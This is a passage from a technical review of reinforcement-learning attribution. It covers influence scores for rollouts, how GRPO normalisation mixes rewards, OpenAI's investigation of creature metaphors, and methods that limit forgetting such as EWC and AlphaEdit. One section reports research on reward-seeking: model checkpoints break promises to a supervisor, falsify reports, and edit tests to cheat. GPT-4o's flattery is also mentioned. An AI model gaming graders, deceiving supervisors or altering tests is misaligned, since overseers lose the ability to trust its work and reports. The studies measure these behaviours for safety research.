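The optimisation term P equals I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian, which describes how the loss gradient changes as the weights change. Each later update multiplies the shift by P. In a model with one weight, a Hessian of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, P is 0.8, so after ten updates about 11% of the original shift is left. With a Hessian of −2, P is 1.2, and the shift grows to about six times its original size over ten updates. TracIn in effect sets P to 1, so it doesn't account for these changes.

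The sampling term S accounts for the new data and equals −η times the average of ∇ℓ(x)∇log π(x)ᵀ over the batch. If a shift makes a rewarded answer more common, the model receives more rewards for that answer in the next round, which pushes the weights further in the same direction. If S is 0.1 in the one-weight example and each round has one update, the factor per round becomes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. After ten rounds, 35 per cent of the shift remains instead of 11 per cent. S is zero for the rest of the round that contains the sample, because the data for that round already exist.

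The program can compute the scores of all samples in one backward pass through the training run, without tracking a separate shift for each, but it needs the weights and data from every update. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent rather than an optimiser such as AdamW, though Liu and colleagues still got useful scores in some experiments that used such an optimiser.

### How well the scores predict retraining

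To test RL-IF, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two consecutive rounds of PPO. For each robot, they chose 100 random groups of 4,096 records, removed one group at a time, and retrained 32 times with freshly collected data. They added up the influence scores in each group and checked whether ranking the groups by total score gave the same order as ranking them by measured effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

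| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, whose score on Ant was indistinguishable from zero. The sampling term made no visible difference, even though the retraining runs collected new data and so could have shown one.

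This is consistent with Rege's theorem, which shows only that replay can fail in some environments. Sampling also had little opportunity to matter in this test. With only two rounds, a record from the first round could affect the collected data once, and a record from the second could not affect them at all. The learning rate was 0.0001 and the Hessians were large, so changes in the optimisation dominated.

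The result was different on FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times as high and the loss much less curved. When Liu and colleagues removed single records there, the ordinary correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.69 ± 0.04 for full RL-IF, 0.46 ± 0.16 without the sampling term, and 0.54 ± 0.17 for TracIn. The uncertainties are large, but this is reasonable evidence that sampling can matter even over two rounds. It also shows that modelling later optimisation while ignoring later data is not always better than ignoring both.

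Nobody has run an equivalent test over hundreds of rounds of language-model training. The learning rates are tiny, which favours replay, but small changes in the data have much longer to build up. The winner-take-all pattern that Nguyen and colleagues described builds up this way, and holding the later rollouts fixed would hide it.

### Removing harmful samples

Influence scores can be useful even when they are too noisy to explain a behaviour. Hu and colleagues filter out records with negative scores in each round before updating the policy, a method called iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). Liu and colleagues extend this to several rounds with a method called RINSE:

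- The program trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if performance falls.
- It scores every record from those rounds with the version of RL-IF that omits the sampling term.
- It discards some of the records with the most negative scores, returns to the starting weights, and trains again on the rest.

Across six control tasks, RINSE needed about 43 per cent fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Scoring and retraining increased the computing time of each round by 62 to 128 per cent. RINSE still reached its targets sooner than PPO in four tasks, but took slightly longer on Ant and 16 per cent longer on FrozenLake. On HalfCheetah, very aggressive filtering gave worse final results than no filtering.

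Another experiment with RINSE used PPO to train a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a hate-speech classifier. In each of 300 rounds, the model wrote 64 continuations of 30 tokens, and training updated only a small adapter. RINSE looked two rounds ahead and discarded up to 10 per cent of the samples. On average, it reduced toxicity on held-out prompts more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. At equal toxicity, the model's text was no less fluent or varied.

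The main weakness of this test is the classifier that measured toxicity on the held-out prompts. Liu and colleagues rightly used a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward, but it came from a toolkit for Danish and the model was writing English. Toxicity scores from the English reward classifier also fell faster with RINSE, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

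*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) introduces I-PPO, a related method for language models that filters PPO's rollout buffer using approximate influence scores. Rege classes it as a local method because it considers only recent rollouts. According to Rege, CROPI estimates influence in RLVR from answers collected in advance, which avoids generating new rollouts but measures something slightly different from what re-collecting them would measure.

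A filter succeeds if the samples it removes are worse than average as a group, even if it misjudges many of them. Faster training after filtering therefore does not show that any particular rollout caused a particular behaviour.

### A test with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) is the most direct test on language-model rollouts, and it raises doubts about the attribution scores. Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause while training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, then checked whether attribution methods could find that cause.

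Gradient size is a simpler explanation for many of the apparent successes. Nautiyal ranked the training steps by gradient size alone, without using any information about the behaviour. This ranking did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and matched or beat the best behaviour-specific method in two of three training runs.

Gradient size can mislead because an inner product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. Suppose ∇f has length 1. A rollout whose gradient has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.05 with ∇f scores 0.5, while one with length 1 and a similarity of 0.3 scores only 0.3, although its direction is much more specific to the behaviour. The larger gradient may have had more influence, since it changed the model more. But it would also score highly for many other behaviours, so its score is poor evidence that the rollout taught the model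 this one. Liu and colleagues compared RL-IF with TracIn and random scores, but not with gradient size alone.

Fluency caused a similar problem. After the model had fully learned the behaviour, fluency was at least as good as any gradient method Nautiyal compared at predicting which outputs showed it. Once Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the results for individual rollouts varied between training runs and even between sets of answers generated by the same model. This evidence comes from one independent study of one small model, but the study is a stricter test than measuring whether filtering speeds up training, because the cause of the behaviour was known.

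### What a correlation of 0.2 supports

A rank correlation of 0.2 means that the scores contain some information about the effect of removing data. If scores and effects followed a joint normal distribution, for example, the higher-scoring of two random groups of records would have the higher effect about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Under the same assumption, if a developer discarded the worst-scoring tenth of the groups, about 64 per cent of them would be worse than the typical group. That may be enough to improve training, but over a third of the discarded groups would be no worse than typical.

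The scores may be somewhat better than their correlation with the measured effects suggests, because even the average of 32 retraining runs contains noise, which lowers the correlation. But the test used groups of thousands of records from robot control over two rounds, so it provides little evidence about whether a single rollout, early in a long run, caused a language model to stop writing partial products.

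To support that claim, a developer can use the scores to shortlist rollouts, then return to a checkpoint from before those rollouts, remove them as a group, and retrain several times with fresh data. The developer also needs comparison runs that remove other rollouts with gradients of similar size. If partial products return only when the shortlisted rollouts are missing, those rollouts probably contributed to the change. This result would apply only to the group, and measuring each rollout's contribution would require further retraining.

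## Telling several reward signals apart in a production model

Retraining without a group of rollouts removes every reward those rollouts earned. Companies that train chatbots usually score each answer in several ways at once, so a developer who has found the rollouts that produced a habit may still not know which score was responsible. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' opinions and agreement with the company's written guidelines among the things ChatGPT's rewards have to cover.

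### Why a sum of rewards is hard to take apart

Suppose a training program gives each answer a task reward and a style reward and adds them. If the advantage is the total reward minus its average, it is also the sum of a task advantage and a style advantage. The policy-gradient step then splits in the same way:

Δθ = η · A_task · ∇log π(y|x) + η · A_style · ∇log π(y|x)

A developer who recorded both rewards could work out exactly how much each one contributed to this step, unless training used clipping, an adaptive optimiser or GRPO's normalisation. With any of these, the update is no longer the sum of the updates that each reward would produce alone.

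Clipping depends on the sign of the total advantage, so the effects of rewards computed separately may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a token is already 30 per cent more likely than when it was sampled, and the clipping margin is 20 per cent. A task advantage of +0.3 alone would have no further effect, because the token has already risen past the margin. A style advantage of −0.5 alone would have its full effect, lowering the token's probability. The separate effects add up to −0.5, but the combined advantage is −0.2 and is not clipped, so the actual effect is −0.2.

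AdamW has a similar effect on individual weights. At each step, it moves any weight with a steady gradient by about the learning rate, so two rewards that steadily push a weight the same way move it no further together than either would alone.

Normalisation can change the balance between the rewards much more. In a hypothetical example, the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the style reward is 0.2 or 0, and the model makes four attempts at each problem.

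| Group of four answers | Total rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, two with good style | 1.2, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| The same, with a style reward of only 0.02 | 1.02, 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two correct, no style reward in use | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two correct, one of each kind with good style | 1.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0 | +1.18, +0.78, −0.78, −1.18 |

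In the first group, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are ±0.1/0.1 = ±1. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get ±0.87.) The task reward is the same for all four answers and cancels, so the update depends only on the style reward. Making the style reward ten times smaller would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The third group has the same advantages as the first, but they come entirely from the task reward, so the two groups can't be distinguished from a log that contains only the advantages.

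The last group shows why the contributions don't add. Either reward alone would give advantages of ±1, and adding the two sets of advantages would give +2, 0, 0 and −2. The actual advantages are quite different, and style accounts for only ±0.20 of each.

The style reward also gains influence as the model improves. If the model solves a problem half the time, all four attempts succeed in 6 per cent of groups. At a success rate of 90 per cent, all four succeed in 66 per cent of groups. In those groups, the style reward alone determines the update whenever the answers differ in style. Bay and Yearick's figure of 44 per cent for groups that provide no training signal assumed a single reward. With a second reward, those groups can still change the model, but only through that reward.

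### Small rewards with large effects

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) found an extreme case of this in agents trained with GRPO. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent received 10 points for completing its task and nothing for failing. It also received a small reward at each step, scaled by 0.1, for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward accounted for most of the differences in reward between attempts, and normalisation scaled those differences up to the usual size.

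Every ALFWorld run that kept the prediction reward and the ordinary normalisation collapsed. By the end, the agents predicted their surroundings almost perfectly, but their success rate was 1 per cent or less whether the reward was scaled by 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the prediction reward. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in these environments, although it comes from one independent researcher's preprint and from a reward that an agent can easily exploit by staying where nothing changes. A penalty for invalid actions was also about as large as the prediction reward, and Wang's program did not log how much each contributed to the spread within a group.

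Normalising a sum of rewards also discards information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two answers, each scored by two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO gives the same advantages when the totals are 0 and 1 as when they are 0 and 2, so an answer that satisfies both rewards gets no more credit than one that satisfies a single reward. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish between different combinations of rewards with the same total.

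GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, applies the weights, adds the results and rescales them across the batch. In the all-correct group above, the task advantage would be zero and the style advantage ±1. A style weight of 0.2 would reduce the latter to ±0.2 before the final rescaling, so the weight no longer cancels within the group. GDPO also computes a separate advantage for each reward, which a developer could record. But all the rewards still update the same model parameters, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that their gradients can still interfere.

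Even when rewards are normalised separately, a reward's weight isn't a reliable guide to its effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, and lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME problems changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO, and the weight made a clear difference only at 0.25. The researchers' explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right.

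Omitting the standard deviation, as Wang did, can also fail. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format. With ordinary GRPO, 76 per cent of its outputs had the correct format.

OpenAI ran into the problem of mixed rewards in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. The changes may have interacted, or each may have added too little flattery to notice on its own. Testing them one at a time could not distinguish these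 possibilities.

### OpenAI's investigation of creature metaphors

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. It is the most detailed public account of a company tracing a released model's habit to one of its rewards. However, the training data and the rewards are not public, and press reports such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat OpenAI's figures without checking them independently.

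The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These figures link the change to a release but not to a reward, because a new release can differ from the last in many ways and users may have asked about different things. The blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* points out that OpenAI published neither absolute rates nor confidence intervals.

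Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average other response. A general fashion for the word is therefore an unlikely explanation.

It doesn't separate the reward's effect from the prompt's, however. The Nerdy personality worked through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt asked for playful language and described the world as strange, which might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never received the Nerdy reward. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. To measure how much the reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the model again without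 it, then give both models the same prompt and questions.

OpenAI next used Codex, its programming agent, to help compare the rewards given to reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those given to other outputs for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

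This is the strongest step in the investigation, because comparing outputs for the same task removes differences in subject. It showed that the reward tended to favour outputs that contained the words, but the words may not have caused the higher scores. A playful answer could score well for its tone and just happen to mention a goblin. OpenAI could check this without retraining the model by replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word and scoring the answer again.

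OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference could matter. If training could adjust each answer separately, the log-odds of an answer containing the word would rise at each step by roughly the learning rate times the gap in average advantage between answers with and without the word. An increase of 0.01 per step would multiply the odds by 7.4 after 200 steps. The audit shows that the reward pushed the model toward using the word. Only a training run without that reward would show how much of the rise it caused, because other rewards and training data also affected the model.

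### How the habit left its original prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words also appeared without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model used them during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, both rates would triple if they rose from 2 to 6 per cent with the prompt and from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent without it.

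If the reward made creature words more likely by changing weights that the model uses under both prompts, both rates should rise together, as they did. But a second reward that favoured creature words, or training examples that contained them, could also raise both rates. If OpenAI's explanation is right, mentions without the prompt should stay level in a run without the Nerdy reward. A rise in that run would mean that something else was contributing.

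An independent experiment shows that this kind of spread is plausible. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used supervised fine-tuning to make two small open models mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under the others. The habit spread widely from some prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and hardly at all from others. Across this and three other behaviours, the trained behaviour tended to spread further when the training prompt produced activations similar to those with no system prompt. The correlation between distance from the no-prompt activations and how far the behaviour stayed limited to its training prompt was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The goblin training examples all contained the word, which is a much stronger training signal than a reward that slightly favours it.

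OpenAI also describes how the reward can act through supervised data. The reward makes the word more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to use the word even more. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

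Finding the words in the data shows that this route existed, but not how much it contributed. Zhao and colleagues give some reason to take this route seriously. They trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under another prompt. The effect of the second round spread much more widely to other prompts. The gap between the mention rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

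Supervised data also complicates the retraining test. Suppose OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 again without the Nerdy reward but kept the same supervised examples. Some of those examples would still contain goblins because an earlier model shaped by the reward wrote them. Replaying the same examples would measure the reward's effect within one training run. Measuring its whole effect across several generations of models would require recollection, which here means training the earlier model without the reward and using it to generate new examples.

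OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Withdrawing a personality from ChatGPT does not by itself retrain the model, so the drop is evidence about the prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures unless they were relevant.

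OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered such words out of its training data. Doing both is a sensible repair, but if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, that wouldn't show which change worked. Finding out would take four training runs, one for each combination of reward kept or removed and data filtered or unfiltered. OpenAI's account gives no results from such runs. Its explanation is still the most likely one, because the audit found a reward that favours the words and the mentions were concentrated where OpenAI used that reward. It is still unknown how much of the habit came from each of the reward, the prompt and the supervised data.

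### Does the model follow whatever the grader rewards?

Searching for a word works when a habit has an obvious marker. Training on many different rewards could also teach a model a more general tendency to work out what the grader (whatever process scores the outputs) will reward, and do that. This tendency need not come from any single reward, and it is invisible while the grader rewards what the developers want.

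Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

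grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

If the first copy uses double quotes in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

The documents need to describe an opposing preference. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that others shared it, so a model that started using double quotes might have been trying to please users.

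Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

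A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
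| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it received any documents. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task therefore didn't make it less honest, and most of the gap comes from the fall to 9 per cent when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

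To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

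They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. Neither cheating model was compared with one trained on the same tasks without a way to cheat, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning on code in general.

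The test changes the model's beliefs, so it gives better evidence about why the model acts as it does than the model's written reasoning alone. It gives much weaker evidence about which reward is responsible. The trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also change more than the intended belief, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly on unrelated prompts. A small gap is hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents while it worked.

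A similar experiment could show whether the goblins were a habit or an attempt to please the grader. One copy of the model would learn from documents that graders enjoy creature metaphors and users dislike them, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies could recall the documents but mentioned goblins equally often, the mentions would probably be a habit that no longer depended on what the model expected a grader to reward.

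## Limiting the update so that other knowledge survives

Once a developer has traced an unwanted habit to a reward, removing the habit usually means training the model again, which can damage its other knowledge. Several methods try to prevent this damage, most by restricting how the weights or outputs can change during training. Each method protects only part of what the model knows, and the protection is rarely exact.

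### A KL penalty towards the starting model

With a KL penalty, PPO and GRPO no longer maximise the reward alone. Chen and colleagues write the objective as

J = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could adjust every answer separately, it would end at a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). Answers with the same reward would then keep their original proportions.

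In the earlier example, the model named Lima, Cusco, Arequipa or Quito as a city in Peru. Suppose a correct city earns a reward of 1, Quito earns 0, and β is 0.5. Quito's probability falls from 0.010 to 0.0014, while Cusco's rises from 0.200 to 0.202. Without the KL term, a single large penalty on Quito lowered Cusco's probability to 0.139.

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but also limits what it can learn. A model that answers correctly 25 per cent of the time would end at 71 per cent with a β of 0.5, but only 35 per cent with a β of 2.

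The formula describes the end of an ideal training run. It also covers only the training prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly protect answers to other prompts, such as a question about Ecuador.

Experimental results differ on how much the KL penalty helps. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), a model learned a series of tasks with GRPO. Removing the penalty did not lower its final average accuracy, although training became unstable on the later tasks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found a trade-off on small graph-planning problems. Without the penalty, the model kept forgetting what it had learned from supervised training, but a strong penalty made it hard to learn anything new.

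*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in models trained with GRPO to refuse harmful requests. Without a KL penalty, the models became much safer but lost general ability. With the penalty, they kept more of that ability but were much less safe than without it, which the researchers attribute to the penalty keeping them close to an unsafe starting model.

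These results are consistent with each other if the penalty matters mainly when the reward would otherwise move the model far from its starting point. On-policy training often stays close to the starting model even without a KL penalty, as Shenfeld and colleagues found.

### Training on retained examples

A developer can also keep examples of the old behaviour and mix them into the new training data. If the original data are no longer available, the developer can train the new model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of the old one, as in Learning without Forgetting, a method Li and Hoiem published in 2017.

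*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, both in base models and in models that had learned to follow instructions. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate, which takes far fewer steps than a low one, without forgetting much. A language model can also generate text that resembles its pretraining data, which developers can replay if they don't have the original.

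The same paper describes adding a KL penalty on the old data. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one measures drift on prompts outside the new task. Training keeps the error low on the retained examples, but it protects other knowledge only if the model generalises from them.

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* that replaying too little old data may fail to preserve reasoning, while replaying too much can hinder the new task.

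### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't need old examples during the new training. It makes weights more expensive to move if they mattered for the old task. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

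Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the old answers with respect to weight i. Fᵢ is large when a small change to that weight would noticeably change those answers.

According to *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), the squared term in EWC comes from approximating the log-probability of the weights, given the old data, as a parabola around the old solution. This approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move away from that solution.

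The formula above has one number per weight, so it doesn't account for changes to different weights that cancel each other out. A complete version would also include a number for every pair of weights, but a model with eight billion weights has too many pairs to store.

For example, the earlier yes-or-no model gives yes a probability of 0.802 on the arithmetic question that invites a yes, x′ = (0.6, 0.8). To protect this answer, EWC multiplies 0.802 × 0.198 = 0.159 by the square of each feature, which gives Fisher values of 0.057 and 0.102.

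The penalty on the question about Peru lowered this probability by changing the weights by (−0.538, 0). With λ = 1, EWC would add 0.0165 to the loss for this change. A change of (−0.344, +0.258) would not affect the output for x′, because 0.6 × (−0.344) + 0.8 × 0.258 = 0. EWC would still add 0.0135 for it, almost as much as for the harmful change.

EWC also depends on the data used to estimate the Fisher values. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used MMLU, to protect the model's knowledge of many subjects. With these values, EWC gives little protection to a weight that matters for some other fact but hardly affects the answers to MMLU questions. Even a well-protected weight can move if the improvement on the new task outweighs the penalty for moving it.

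### Projecting the update

Projection removes the part of an update that would change a protected answer and applies the rest. Orthogonal gradient descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores a gradient G′ for each protected output. *FOGO* (2026) gives the new update direction as

G_new = G − Σ (⟨G, G′⟩ / ⟨G′, G′⟩) · G′

The formula requires the stored gradients to be at right angles to each other, so the program first converts them into an equivalent set that meets this condition.

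In the yes-or-no model, the penalty on the question about Peru acts along the direction (1, 0). Its inner product with x′ is 0.6, and x′ has length 1, so the projection subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), leaving (0.64, −0.48). With the same step size as before, the weights change by −0.538 × (0.64, −0.48) = (−0.344, +0.258). The table gives the probability of "yes" after each kind of update.

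| Question | Features | Before | Ordinary penalty | Projected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About Peru, inviting a yes (penalised) | x = (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.658 |
| About arithmetic, inviting a yes (protected) | x′ = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.802 | 0.746 | 0.802 |
| About arithmetic, neutral wording | x″ = (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.779 |
| About arithmetic, inviting a no | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.550 | 0.628 | 0.649 |

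The projection protects x′ completely but makes the penalty less effective on x. It also changes the answer to x″, which the ordinary penalty did not change. Lowering x to 0.614 again would take a projected step 1.56 times as large, which would raise x″ to 0.803.

Training on retained examples has the same side effect here. Suppose the developer applies the ordinary penalty and then trains on x′ until its probability returns to 0.802. This training can move the weights only along (0.6, 0.8), so it ends at the same weights as the projection.

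Now suppose the developer protects x″ as well. The model has only two weights, and x′ and x″ point in different directions, so any change to the weights affects at least one of them, and the projected update is zero. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) treats no step as the correct outcome in such cases, but the model then learns nothing from the penalty.

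Gradient episodic memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, is less strict. It changes the update only if the update would increase the loss on stored examples. If the correct answer to x′ is no, the ordinary penalty improves the model's answer, so this method leaves the update unchanged. It can therefore keep useful generalisation, but someone has to supply the correct answers.

Both methods need a lot of memory for large models. A stored gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so protecting 1,000 outputs of an eight-billion-weight model could require storing eight trillion numbers. In a deep network, the protection is also only approximate, because each gradient describes the effect of small changes from one set of weights.

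### AlphaEdit and the null space

Another form of projection needs less computation and preserves the outputs of individual weight matrices for protected inputs. A matrix W turns an input vector k into the output Wk, and a weight change Δ leaves that output the same if Δk = 0. If every altered matrix meets this condition for a protected prompt, each layer passes the same values to the next, and the model's answer doesn't change. The projection meets the condition by restricting Δ to the null space, which consists of the input directions that no protected prompt uses.

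*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to knowledge editing, which replaces chosen facts by calculating a weight change directly instead of training on a reward. It used 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to represent the knowledge to preserve.

The protected inputs are so numerous that together they use almost every direction at least slightly, which would leave no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the protected inputs use it, is at most 0.01. The sample also leaves out most of what the model knows. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting errors accumulate over successive edits.

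Fang, Jiang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT by making 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 8B in batches of 100. MEMIT penalises changes to preserved knowledge but doesn't prevent them. The table gives success rates in per cent on the CounterFact dataset, in which the edits replace true facts with false ones.

| Method | Edited facts | Edited facts, reworded | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
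| None | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, and the model's scores on six general language tests remained stable through 3,000 edits. But accuracy on neighbouring facts, which concern similar subjects and the same relation, still fell by 21.6 percentage points. These facts are hard to protect because their inputs resemble those of the edited facts.

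### When edits accumulate

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the success rate on edited facts had dropped to 48–49 per cent in all four models, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and the model had also become worse at telling which requests to refuse.

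The point at which AlphaEdit fails is less certain. Suresh and Hariharan could not explain why GPT-J's success rate recovered from 48 per cent at 5,000 edits to 98 per cent at 10,000. They also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, but could not tell whether the editing or the published code caused this.

Independent evidence indicates that long sequences of edits damage a model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to LLaMA3 and tracked the strongest patterns in its weight matrices. The patterns changed little at first but had rotated far from their original directions by the end, as the model's general abilities collapsed.

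AlphaEdit also worked poorly on some models with different designs. After 2,000 edits, the success rate was 99.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B but only 48.9 per cent in Phi-3 and 45.3 per cent in Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2's extra normalisation step rescales the edited layer's output, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't allow for.

### Protecting the wrong sample

The choice of protected examples can determine which abilities survive an update. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the editing method the same and changed only the sample of text that defined the knowledge to preserve. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B scored 10.9 per cent on the mathematics test GSM8K when the sample came from Wikipedia, but 79.9 per cent when the model had generated the sample.

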